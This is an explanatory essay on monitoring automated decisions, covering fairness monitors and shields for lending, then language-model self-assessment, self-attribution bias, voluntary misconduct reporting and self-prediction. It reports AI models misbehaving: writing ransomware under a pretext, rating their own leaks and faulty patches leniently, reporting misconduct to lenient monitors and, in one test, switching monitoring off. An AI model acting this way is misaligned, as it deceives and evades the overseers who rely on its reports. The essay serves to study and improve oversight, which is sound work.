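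Henzinger and colleagues built monitors for processes with this kind of memory and tested them on simulated lending and college admissions, where they knew the true values. In the easier tests, the monitor received every step of the process, such as the applicant's group, the decision and whether the borrower repaid. It took 13 microseconds to update its estimate of the gap in approval rates and 54 microseconds to update its estimate of "social burden", the average amount that qualified students spend to reach a college's cut-off. The intervals, averaged over ten runs, were centred on the true values.

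In the harder test, the monitor couldn't see part of the process. The lending model had 171 internal states, and the monitor had to rely on an upper bound of about 170,000 steps for the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. After some 700 million steps, the monitor's best estimate had nearly settled, but its guaranteed interval for the approval gap still ran from −100 to +100 points. The researchers calculated that narrowing the error to 10 points would take about a trillion observations, or millions of years at 8,000 applications a month.

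They blame the loose bound and the divisions in the calculation, and a second experiment supports blaming the bound. For a small artificial process with a true mixing time of about 7 steps, a cautious bound of 205 produced much wider intervals. The width grows with the square root of the bound, so a bound 27 times too large requires 27 times as much data for the same width. Computing speed was not the obstacle, so a lender in this position would do better to record more of the process than to buy a faster monitor.

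### Writing the condition down

RTLola is a language for describing what a monitor should compute from streams of incoming data. With the probability operators that Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, added to it, the lender's condition might look like this:

```
input approved : Bool
input group_a : Bool
trigger @1d abs(approved.prob(given: group_a, over: 30d)
              - approved.prob(given: ¬group_a, over: 30d)) > 0.1
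```

The first two lines declare the data that arrives with each decision. Once a day, the trigger computes each group's approval rate over the last 30 days and raises an alarm if the rates differ by more than 10 percentage points. The symbol ¬ means "not". The lender could add credit history to the condition after "given" to separate a change in the approval rule from a change in the mix of applicants.

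The trigger compares two estimates with a limit and has no margin of error, so early on a handful of decisions could set it off. To prevent this, RTLola users can start each rate from a prior guess *γ* with a weight *κ*:

estimate = (approvals + *γκ*) / (decisions + *κ*).

If the lender has approved 2 of its first 10 B applicants, the raw rate is 20%. With a prior of 50% and a weight of 100, the estimate is 52/110, or 47%. The prior matters less as decisions accumulate.

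The method comes from Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, who tried it first on a simulated employer. The monitor raised alarms continuously from about the 85th time step when the employer accepted half the men and a fifth of the women, and raised none when it accepted half of each. The settings greatly affected the results of a second simulation, in which a university assigned seminar places. With a limit of 10 points and a prior weight of 80, random assignment set off 187 times as many alarms as a method designed to equalise acceptance between men and women. With a weight of 30, the ratio was only about 6, because both methods set off alarms by chance. The researchers recommend using simulated data like this to choose the settings. RTLola was also faster than two database programs, one of which took more than 100 seconds to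 process 500 applicants when the condition included the seminar.

Their real data came from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to offend again. The journalism organisation ProPublica had examined its scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. The monitor processed those records as if they were arriving live. It opened a separate record for each defendant at screening, waited 730 days, noted whether the person had reoffended, and added the result to the group's totals. It found the difference in error rates less than a month after the first results came in, but those results took two years to arrive. The researchers consider this delay minor for a tool in long use. That view seems too generous, because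 courts may have used those two years of scores in setting bail and sentences.

FairMon packages the language with an editor and live charts. It cut the part of the COMPAS specification that compares high-risk scores among people who did reoffend from 30 lines to 13. Baumeister and colleagues also connected it to the public database where EU law requires large online platforms to report their moderation decisions. In December 2025, the Google Play Store moderated more than 90% of reported Italian and English content automatically, while the figure for German often fell below 80% on weekdays and approached 100% at weekends. This suggests that human moderators check German content during the working week. The data doesn't show which language group gets better decisions, because the database records how the platform made each decision but not whether it was right.

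### Monitors that change decisions

A fairness shield, the kind of enforcer that Cano Córdoba develops, issues the final decision instead of only raising an alarm. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how the shield chooses which recommendations to overrule. For each applicant, it receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for overruling that recommendation.

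The software that builds the shield works backwards from the end of the period.

1. For every possible final tally of applicants and approvals, it assigns a cost of zero if the gap is within the limit and an infinite cost if it is not.
2. It steps back one decision. For each tally and each kind of applicant who might come next, it compares the expected cost of following the model with the expected cost of overruling it, including the charge for doing so, and keeps the smaller. It then averages these costs, weighted by how often each kind of applicant appears.
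3. It repeats the second step until it reaches the first decision. In use, the shield only looks up the cheaper option.

Suppose the shield has to keep the gap in approval rates between two groups to 10 points over 100 decisions. After 99, the lender has approved 30 of 50 people in group A and 24 of 49 in group B. The last applicant is from group B and the model recommends a decline, which would leave B at 48% and the gap at 12 points. So the shield approves the applicant, which brings B to 50% and the gap to exactly 10. Earlier in the sequence, the shield might have followed the model's recommendation, but only if it could still bring the gap within the limit by the last decision, whoever applied next.

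A shield meets the limit in every sequence of decisions, while most fairness methods only make a model fair on average over many possible sequences. If the developers have misjudged how often each kind of applicant appears, the shield still meets the limit but overrules more decisions than necessary. In tests on four standard datasets, models without a shield broke the limit on approval rates in 44% of cases over 100 decisions, and models with one never did.

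How much accuracy fell depended heavily on the fairness measure. With a 10-point limit on the approval gap, it fell by less than 9 percentage points in every test over a single fixed period. When the shield instead had to equalise approval among people who merited it, accuracy on a German credit dataset fell by more than 50 points, too much for a lender to use the shield.

Applying a shield separately each month also doesn't guarantee fairness over a year. For example, a lender might decline everyone in a month when 1 person from group A and 99 from group B apply, then approve everyone the next month, when 99 from A and 1 from B apply. The two groups have equal approval rates in each month, but over both months A's rate is 99% and B's is 1%. The remedy is to recompute the shield at the start of each period, taking earlier applications and decisions into account. This version met the limit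 every time in the tests, but it is guaranteed to do so only if enough people from both groups apply.

A shield that acts only when the limit is close tends to leave the gap just inside that limit. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) instead describes a shield that overrules decisions at random, with a probability that grows with the imbalance. The main example is a website that should show two companies' advertisements equally often. In one setting, the probability is 4(*m* − 0.5)², where *m* is the first company's share so far. When that share is 40%, the shield gives the first company 4% of the slots meant for the second, and when it is 30%, the shield gives it 16%. If the website's own rate of choosing each company is fixed, a suitably tuned shield brings the share to the target in the long run, even if it has to estimate that rate as it runs. If the rate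 keeps changing in unknown ways, no useful shield can guarantee an exact target, but one whose probability rises steeply enough with the imbalance can still keep the long-run share within a range.

Over 500 decisions on three datasets, these shields ended with an average gap of 2.6 points and changed about 25 decisions. The recomputed shields from the earlier paper ended at 7.2 points and changed about 6. Both were within the 15-point limit, but achieving the smaller gap meant overruling about four times as many decisions.

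The strongest objections to shields concern the applicants whose outcomes they change. The shield approved the hundredth applicant without any information about that applicant's finances, and someone with the same file a day earlier might have been declined. A shield can also close a gap by declining a member of group A whom the model approved. The lender has promised to store a reason for every decline, but the true reason for this one would be the state of the tally that day, which few applicants would accept. Overruling a decline can also harm the borrower by leaving them with a debt they cannot repay.

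One defence of shields is that the model's recommendations can be wrong. If the model underrates group B, some of its declines are mistakes, and a shield that picks out and overrules those declines corrects individual outcomes as well as the average. Cano and colleagues suggest basing the penalty for overruling a decision on the model's confidence, so that the shield changes borderline cases, but their experiments used the same penalty for everyone.

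The objection matters little for advertising slots, where nobody loses much from a single changed decision. For loans, it seems decisive to me against rules of this kind, and the lender would do better to have a person review the cases the shield picks. That gives up the guarantee, because the reviewer may agree with the model.

### Data the monitor does not have

The monitoring described so far requires knowing each applicant's group, which many lenders do not record. Where the law allows it, they can invite applicants to state their group on a separate form that the loan model never receives, or have an outside body hold the answers and return only totals. Otherwise they have to infer the group from data such as surname and address, and errors in the inference shrink the measured gap. Suppose the groups are the same size and the inference is right for 85% of each. The approval rate is then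 0.85 × 61.5 + 0.15 × 47.5 = 59.4% for people labelled A and 49.6% for people labelled B. The monitor reports a gap of 9.8 points, just inside the limit, when the true gap is 14.

The lender can correct this by checking the inference against a sample of people who have stated their group. In this example, the lender would divide the measured gap by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, which also widens the margin of error by the same factor. The correction fails if the labelling mistakes are related to the decisions. For example, B applicants who live in mostly A neighbourhoods may be more likely both to be mislabelled and to have long credit histories.

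Repayment raises a different problem, because the lender observes it only for people it approved. Cano and colleagues note that the classic loan example in fairness research assumes that everyone's outcome is known, whatever the decision. Without that assumption, some measures become meaningless. For example, if a monitor uses only the repayers it knows about to compute the share of repayers whom the lender approved, that share is 100% for both groups and the gap between them is always zero.

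One remedy is to approve a small random share of the people the model would decline. Suppose the lender approves 1,900 B applicants in a month, of whom 80% repay, and the model would decline another 2,100. With no information about those 2,100, the lender could be approving anywhere from 42% to 100% of the B applicants who would repay. If it approves 2% of the 2,100 at random, it makes 42 extra loans a month, or about 500 in a year. If a fifth of those borrowers repay, the lender can estimate that it turns away about 420 repayers a month and approves 78% of repayers overall, give or take 3 percentage points. But about 34 of the 42 borrowers each month would default, which harms them as well as the lender. Small loans limit the damage. Restricting the experiment to applicants just below the threshold limits it further, but then the lender learns nothing about people far below it. Using credit-bureau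 records of declined applicants who borrowed elsewhere adds no loans or defaults, though those people may have paid higher rates and defaulted because of them.

Even for approved borrowers, the lender learns the outcome late, so it should compare loans of the same age. If it counts every loan without a default as repaid, a group with many new borrowers will look safer than it is, because those borrowers have had little time to default. The COMPAS monitor avoided this error by leaving each defendant out of the totals until the full 730 days had passed.

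### Small groups and moving populations

A lender can treat group B fairly as a whole and still treat older women in group B badly. Suppose 200 of these women apply each month and the lender compares them with 4,000 applicants from group A. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way on the estimated gap. If the lender checks 16 such subgroups and wants a 95% chance that all 16 intervals contain the true gap, the margin grows to 13 points, so a monthly check could miss a very large gap.

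The most dependable remedy is to wait for more data. Over a year the subgroup has 2,400 applicants, and the margin for 16 comparisons falls to about 4 points, so the lender can check large groups monthly and small groups yearly. Adding a prior guess, as in RTLola, makes the monthly figures steadier but can hide the harm. If the lender approves 60 of the 200 women, the raw rate is 30%, and a prior of 50% with a weight of 100 raises it to 37%. People can also read the files of declined applicants in the subgroup, and may find a bad rule long before it shows up in the approval rates. Enforcers help little here, because the shields described above handle only two groups, and Cano and colleagues leave larger numbers of groups to future work.

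The hardest obstacle is that decisions can change the people who apply later. In a loan simulation by She and colleagues, each refusal made the next one more likely. An average over old and new decisions then doesn't describe anyone's current chances.

If the lender knows how much each decision shifts the next approval probability, it can correct for the shifts. The monitor keeps a running total of the shifts so far and subtracts it from each outcome before averaging, which gives an estimate of the original rate. Adding the total back gives the current rate. Suppose every decline lowers B's approval probability by 0.001 percentage points and approvals don't change it. After 2,000 declines, the current rate is 2 percentage points below the original, and the monitor can still use all the earlier decisions to estimate it. However, the interval is only as reliable as the 0.001 figure, which a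 real lender would have to estimate from its own records. If it can't, it should use shorter windows, accept wider margins, and count how many people in each group apply at all.

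## Asking a language model to report on itself

The lender's pay-slip agent is a language model, so unlike the scoring model, it can answer questions about its own work. Staff could ask it four kinds of question:

- *Judge this conversation.* Did the person who sent these files try to deceive the lender?
- *Judge your own action.* You recorded this income as verified. Should you have?
- *State your confidence.* How likely is it that you read the monthly income correctly?
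- *Predict your behaviour.* If a pay slip contained a hidden instruction, how often would you follow it?

The answers draw on different abilities, even if they all sound equally fluent. The agent can judge the sender just by reading the conversation, but to predict how often it would follow a hidden instruction, it needs knowledge about itself that no conversation contains. In experiments, models have been much better at some of these tasks than at others, so the lender needs separate evidence for each question it plans to ask.

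### Judging a conversation that has just ended

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, uses the first kind of question on a large scale. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which has been running since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the service adds a short instruction, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

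*难怪Claude突然封号* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives an example. A user asked Claude for a program to encrypt a folder, supposedly for a company's security exercise, and then asked for it to delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. Claude wrote the program. In the assessment that followed, it classed the conversation as ransomware, recorded that it had not refused, and gave the highest priority score, 10. The user did not see the assessment, and the service left it out of the rest of the conversation.

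Models have for some time helped with requests that they then report as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from 2025, found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful, and that Mistral Large answered more than half. Self-assessment uses this gap between what a model recognises and what it does. Because of the gap, a model's correct judgement that a request is harmful is weak evidence that it will refuse.

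The method needs little extra computation because the model can reuse work it has already done. For every token it reads, a model computes numbers that it needs for writing the tokens that follow. The service stores these numbers in a KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new word. When Claude finishes a reply, the cache still holds the conversation, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a short answer. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a second article from the same site, puts the answer at about 10 tokens and the extra computation at under 2%. Ten tokens is too short for an explanation, so presumably most conversations are harmless and get none. A separate classifier has to read the conversation and the safety rules from the beginning, which can take nearly a quarter of a service's computing power.

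Anthropic trained Claude for this in two stages, according to 凤凰网. In the first stage, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, received the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Anthropic trained Claude to reproduce only the assessments, not the rest of each conversation, so that Claude would not also learn to imitate the harmful replies. In the second stage, Anthropic rewarded Claude for using the right format, spotting violations, choosing the right category and subcategory, recording refusals correctly, and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

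Claude could also recognise kinds of harm that were missing from this training. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on the missing kind hardly fell, staying at 80% or more for fraud.

### What the 78% measures

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier is another language model with detailed instructions, so Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with a better-informed model. That agreement can differ from the share of truly harmful conversations that self-assessment finds.

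Suppose 1,200 conversations are harmful, and the classifier flags 900 of them and misses 300. If self-assessment finds 78% of the 900, it finds 702. Its true recall is then 59% if it finds none of the other 300, and 84% if it finds them all. The lower figure is probably closer, because Claude also learned what to flag from a stronger model, and 凤凰网 notes that Claude inherits any blind spots that model has.

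A 1% false-positive rate gives 10,000 false flags for every million harmless conversations, so staff can't act on each flag. Every night, software groups the day's flags by organisation and passes on the accounts with several serious flags. 凤凰网 reports that more than half of the organisations found this way had set off no other alarm in the previous month. The method found one customer with more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US centre for missing and exploited children. These cases are better evidence of the method's value than the 78%, because they show that it finds serious misuse that other safeguards missed, though they don't show how much misuse it fails to find.

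Results also depend heavily on the size of the model. At the same false-positive rate, Anthropic's smallest test model found about 16% of violations, the next two 44% and 53%, and the largest 96%. Part of the improvement may be because larger models more closely match the large model used to train them. Still, a lender that runs a small, cheap model to read pay slips should expect results closer to the bottom of that range, and would have to do the training itself.

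Self-assessment is much less effective for blocking requests as they happen. In a test with 24 harmful tasks, attackers succeeded at 19 (79%) without blocking and 13 (54%) with it. Blocked attackers could reword their messages and try again. When the system monitored without blocking, it flagged 21 of the 24 attempts, but it didn't prevent the harm, and the user in the ransomware example left with a working program. Silent monitoring suits harms that build up over many requests, such as a fraud scheme that runs for weeks, but does little about a single answer that is dangerous by itself.

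### Judging its own action

If the pay-slip agent marks a forged income as verified, the lender will want to know whether the agent can recognise its mistake. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. They asked ten models to rate the same actions in three settings:

- *In a fresh context:* a user's message presents the action, and the model has no record of having taken it.
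- *In a later turn:* the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user asks for a rating.
- *In the same turn:* the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software faults and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers ran the software's own tests to find out which patches worked. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

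In a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the models rated their own patches in a later turn, and to 0.89 when they did so in the same turn. This loss matters a good deal when someone sets an alarm level. Suppose the ratings of working and faulty patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and the monitor is allowed to flag 5% of working patches. It then catches about 95% of faulty patches at an AUROC of 0.99, but only about 54% at 0.89. The drop is this large because the bias raised the ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones.

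The bias also affected decisions about security. The researchers hid unsafe instructions in code comments, such as to build a database query that an attacker could exploit, and kept only the patches in which the model followed them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when they appeared as its own earlier actions. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

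In a fresh context, statements about authorship, such as "you wrote this", usually moved a model's average score by less than half a point out of 10. The bias appeared when the conversation showed the action as the model's own, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced it. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing something acts as a kind of commitment, but they leave the cause to future work.

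This makes the bias easy to miss, because developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. When another model had written the code, the monitor's AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the patch was presented as the monitor's own earlier reply. A developer who ran only that test would expect an AUROC of 0.99 in use but get about 0.9, and would have chosen the alarm threshold for a more accurate monitor.

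The experiments were short and fairly artificial. Many involved a single patch, and none involved tasks in which an agent takes hundreds of steps. The bias could be weaker in such tasks because the action is further back, or stronger because the agent has built more on it.

### How both results can hold

Anthropic asks for an assessment in the same conversation and reuses the stored context to save money. Khullar and colleagues warn against this design because they found that it makes monitors worse, but their results are compatible with Anthropic's.

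Self-assessment mainly judges the user. In the ransomware case, the user's requests alone justify the alarm, so Claude can condemn them without condemning its own work. In the bias experiments, by contrast, the model judged its own patch or email. Self-assessment has flagged some of Claude's own actions, such as steps an agent took without the user's permission, but 凤凰网 mentions only several such cases, and recall can't be calculated without knowing how many were missed. The 78% may therefore not apply to Claude's own actions.

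Another difference is that Anthropic trained Claude to match the verdicts of a stronger model, whereas the models in the bias experiments answered ordinary prompts. This training could remove some of the leniency, but evidently not all of it, since 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's researchers acknowledge Claude is lenient towards its own recent actions.

Anthropic also measured the 78% figure on a sample of real traffic, so Claude was assessing its own conversations. This avoids the mistake of testing a monitor only on other people's examples.

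Finally, a monitor can be biased and still useful. A model with a recall of 78% when it reports on its own conversation might reach, say, 85% in a fresh context, in which case about a third of its misses would come from the shared conversation. An engineer could measure the difference by giving the same model a sample of the same conversations as documents to judge, with the false-positive rate held at 1%. If the two results are close, the saving in computation is worth the lost recall. The comparison should count user misuse and agent misconduct separately, because the bias is likely to matter more for misconduct.

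### Reporting without being asked

Both methods question the model directly. An agent could also have a button to press when it has done something wrong, so the lender wouldn't have to ask after every step. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested whether models would use such a button.

The researchers gave four open-weight models two tools, one that reported to an AI monitor and one that reported to a human. To file a report, a model had to name its misbehaviour, rate its severity, quote the evidence and explain its choice of monitor. The models also had separate tools for turning each monitor off. The tasks tempted the models to misbehave in three ways. Some maths and science problems came with a hint that could sway the answer, others with what looked like a leaked answer, and some requests for advice included personal details, such as the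 user's age, that could bias the recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, read each whole session and judged whether there was anything to report.

When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. Two stronger instructions raised the number of reports without improving their quality. Requiring the models to use a tool at least once raised reports to 87% of the number of warranted cases, and tying their evaluation to using a tool raised reports to 147%. The figure can exceed 100% because it counts reports of sessions in which GPT-5 found nothing wrong. Almost all the extra reports were about minor matters. Under every instruction, the models reported almost none of the moderately serious cases and none of the severe ones.

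The models also preferred the AI monitor to the human. When the researchers offered a choice between the AI and a junior, senior or lead human monitor, with otherwise identical descriptions, the AI and the junior received most of the reports and the lead received almost none. The models often explained choosing the AI by calling it more efficient or less of a burden, although nothing in the descriptions supported this. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models choose whichever monitor seems most lenient.

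A more innocent explanation for part of this is that the models are bad at judging severity. In one severe case, a model chose the AI monitor because it rated its own misbehaviour as minor. An employee who honestly thinks a problem is trivial would not take it to the director either. If that is the cause, the remedy would be to let software decide who receives a report, which the lender should do in any case.

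A model may also fail to report a hint because it did not realise that the hint swayed its answer, and this is hard to distinguish from unwillingness. The researchers argue that a missing report shows unwillingness because these models are skilled at using tools, but that skill does not ensure that a model notices what swayed it. The results on turning monitors off are more suggestive of unwillingness. In a version of the test where the first two attempts to use a tool failed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned monitoring off in 47% of runs with two monitors, while two of the other models did so in at most 3% of runs.

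The test used only 50 cases for each kind of misbehaviour, and GPT-5 rated only some of them as severe. "Never" therefore means that the models reported none of this small number of severe cases. A larger test might well find a few reports. Even so, the lender shouldn't rely on an agent to report its own worst mistakes, and it certainly shouldn't give the agent a tool that turns the monitor off.

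### Predicting how it would behave

Before buying a model, the lender might ask it how it would treat applicants, or what it would do with a suspicious pay slip. This takes far less work than building a test for each situation. But a sensible answer might reflect only what the model has learned about AI systems in general.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. They used nine existing tests of behaviour, covering areas such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who is wrong. They measured how often each model misbehaved in each of the many situations in a test. They then asked the model to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the predictions track the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 means they don't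 track them at all. For comparison, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

| What the model received | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Telling the models that the question was about them did not improve their predictions of their own behaviour. When a model was given its record in other situations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with its behaviour, but a different model given the same record reached 0.28. The average behaviour of the other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

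Part of the failure comes from flat denial. When the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected, it answered 0% for every subject. A constant answer can't distinguish riskier situations from safer ones, so it scored zero. Asking a model which of two situations was more likely to make it misbehave worked better, with a correlation of 0.22, perhaps because the model didn't have to state an incriminating number. Predicted rates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself than about AI agents in general.

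In some of the tests, models are so similar that each has little distinctive behaviour to predict. For example, they mostly agree on which academic subjects are hard, and only about 4% of the measurable variation there was specific to a model. In a test of whether agents follow company policy, about 97% of the measurable variation was specific to a model, and the models still failed to predict it. Those predictions are harder, though, because the model saw only the start of a long interaction. Larger models did not do detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

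Models can also mispredict how a very simple change to a task will affect their answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a school maths problem whose answer is 623. This changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When they showed each model both versions and asked whether its answer would change, both models answered no. In a programming task, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but it used them in one of five attempts.

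These results show that the lender cannot rely on the agent's description of its own behavior. If the agent says that it would never follow an instruction hidden in a pay slip, its answer only reflects how AI systems usually describe themselves. The lender still has to test the agent by uploading some pay slips that contain hidden instructions.

### What training changes

Researchers can measure what a model actually does, so they can also train it to describe its behaviour more accurately, as Zeng and colleagues did.

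1. Take a question and a proposed edit to it, such as an added sentence.
2. Run the model several times on each version and record whether its usual answer changes.
3. Ask the model whether the edit would change its answer.
4. Reward it if its prediction matches the recorded result.

The researchers trained the models on questions from about 100 datasets and on other tasks, such as predicting how often a given word would appear in the model's replies. They then tested the models on four datasets kept out of the training. To score the results fairly, they subtracted the score a simple guesser would get. For example, if a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, a guesser that always says "no change" is right 95% of the time, so a model that also scores 95% has a skill of zero.

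Training raised the overall skill of models from three open-weight families, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. But the training did not consistently give the models special access to their own workings. They may just have become better at predicting how language models behave. That is useful to someone who needs accurate predictions, but it is no reason to trust a model's account of why it did something.

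Blandfort and Pawar found less transfer. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions about that behaviour, but the gains did not spread widely to other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour itself, so the model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training. Zeng and colleagues face the same risk, since they usually recorded the correct answers before training. They consider this reasonable because their training changes the model only slightly.

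They trained the models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Engineers can load an adapter only when they ask for a report, so the model's normal work is unaffected. The lender's agent would still read pay slips exactly as it did in testing, and a slightly different version of it would write the reports. However, an adapter trained for one model won't fit the next, and its reports need the same testing as any others. Anthropic's training partly achieves the same goal by scoring only the assessment, but as 凤凰网 describes it, the same network writes both the assessment and the replies.

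Training may also affect whether a model reports at all. Golchin and Wetter describe an earlier experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained agents to report their own scheming through a tool. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did, so the 16% rate for voluntary reports applies to models without such training. However, the training needs examples of already identified misconduct, and a model may learn to report only what resembles them.

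### Using stated confidence to trigger a check

The lender could ask the pay-slip agent how sure it is of each reading and send the doubtful ones to a person. This works if the agent gives wrong readings lower numbers than right ones, even if the numbers themselves are inaccurate. For example, an agent that gives 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong is badly overconfident, but checking every reading rated below 97% would catch all the errors.

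An agent can look well calibrated even though its stated confidence is useless for triggering checks. Suppose it is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 95%. Its average confidence matches its accuracy, but nothing distinguishes the readings that need checking from the rest. For this reason, the agent would get a zero on the skill score that Zeng and colleagues use. Their benchmark includes questions about how likely a model is to answer correctly. They found that models' ability to describe themselves was limited, varied from task to task, and had no simple link to how capable the models were.

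The ratings that models gave their own patches were also a form of stated confidence, so their AUROC of 0.89 suggests how well such a trigger might work. Suppose the agent reads 8,000 pay slips a month and misreads 400, and staff have time to check 800. Checking 800 at random would find about 40 of the errors. With an AUROC of 0.89 and the same bell-curve assumption as before, checking the 800 least confident readings would find about 240. With an AUROC of 0.99, which models reached in a fresh context, it would find about 380. Pay slip readings may be easier or harder to judge than code, so the lender has to measure its own AUROC by having people check a random sample of several hundred readings.

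Even a good trigger misses errors that the agent was confident about. In the 0.89 case, about 160 errors remain among the other 7,200 readings, and the lender would never learn about them without also checking a random sample of those readings. If staff check 300 each month, they should find about seven errors, and a sudden rise to 20 would show that the trigger had stopped working.

The lender should also count the checks by group. If people in group B more often work for small employers with unusual pay slips, the agent will be less confident about those slips, and group B will wait longer for decisions. The approval gap will not show this delay, though more accurate readings may justify it.

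### Rules for using self-reports

When the lender wants a verdict on something the agent did, it should ask in a fresh context. The software copies the record of the task into a new conversation, presents it as material to review, and leaves out any sign that the reviewing model took the action. This costs more because the model has to read everything again. If a fresh check costs a quarter as much as the original work and self-assessment in the original context costs 2%, self-assessing every task would cost as much as a fresh check of about one task in twelve. The lender could do both, using self-assessment for every task and fresh checks for a random sample, plus every task that changed an applicant's verification status. Even in a fresh context, the same model may repeat its original mistake, so a different model is better for the most serious decisions.

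The lender also has to test the monitor on actions that the agent itself produced. Staff can create several hundred pay slips with known incomes, put hidden instructions in some of them, and let the agent process them all. They then ask the monitor for verdicts in the same format that the live system will use, and set the alarm level from the results. They can't substitute mistakes made by other models, because the monitor may not be lenient toward those. Staff have to repeat the test whenever the model or the wording of the question changes.

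Self-reports should play no part in choosing between models. Suppose a lender is comparing two models. One predicts that it would follow a hidden instruction in a pay slip one time in a thousand, and the other predicts one time in fifty. The second model's prediction may just be more accurate. If the lender tests each model on 500 pay slips with hidden instructions, and the first follows the instructions in 30 of them while the second does so in 5, the lender should buy the second.

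## Watching for harm to society and breaches of ethical rules

An AI system can do harm without making any single decision that looks wrong. Suppose a chatbot tends to take the user's side in arguments between couples. Each answer may be reasonable, since the chatbot has only one person's account, but over millions of conversations this slight bias could end relationships that would have recovered. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, reports that nearly half of the chats seeking life advice concern relationships and other interpersonal problems.

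### Why the system's own records miss it

A monitor that judges conversations one at a time would pass every one of these, because the harm comes from their combined effect. The harm also appears late. A couple might separate months after the advice, and the user has no reason to tell the chatbot. The partner may never have used it. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) describes people in this position as having a passive role, and its examples include people whose loan applications are assessed by a bank's software.

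The hardest problem is the lack of a comparison group. Some couples would separate even without the chatbot, and the developer needs to know how many. Comparing users with non-users doesn't answer this, because the two groups differ to begin with. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress. People who ask a chatbot for emotional support are therefore more likely to be distressed than other users, whatever effect the chatbot has on them.

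OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so it is unclear whether heavy use made them lonelier or lonely people used it more.

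### A recommender that changes the tastes it measures

Some systems also change the standard their operators judge them by. Suppose a video service measures success by how much viewers enjoy its recommendations. One viewer rates science clips 6 out of 10 and angry political clips 4. After a few months of mostly political clips, the viewer has got used to them and now rates them 8 and science clips 3. The service's dashboard correctly shows that enjoyment has risen from 6 to 8, but it doesn't show that, judged by the viewer's original tastes, enjoyment has fallen from 6 to 4.

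*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) measured this effect in simulated users, whose tastes the researchers could observe directly. They scored the same recommendations against three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used for scoring | Recommender trained only for enjoyment | Recommender with a penalty for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
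| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

An operator who sees only the top row would choose the recommender without the penalty. A real service has to estimate tastes from behaviour, which makes the shift harder to see. When the researchers used estimates, the unpenalised recommender scored 5.58 by final tastes and 1.28 by starting tastes, a gap of 4.3 points compared with the true gap of 7.6. A monitor using these estimates would have detected the problem but understated it.

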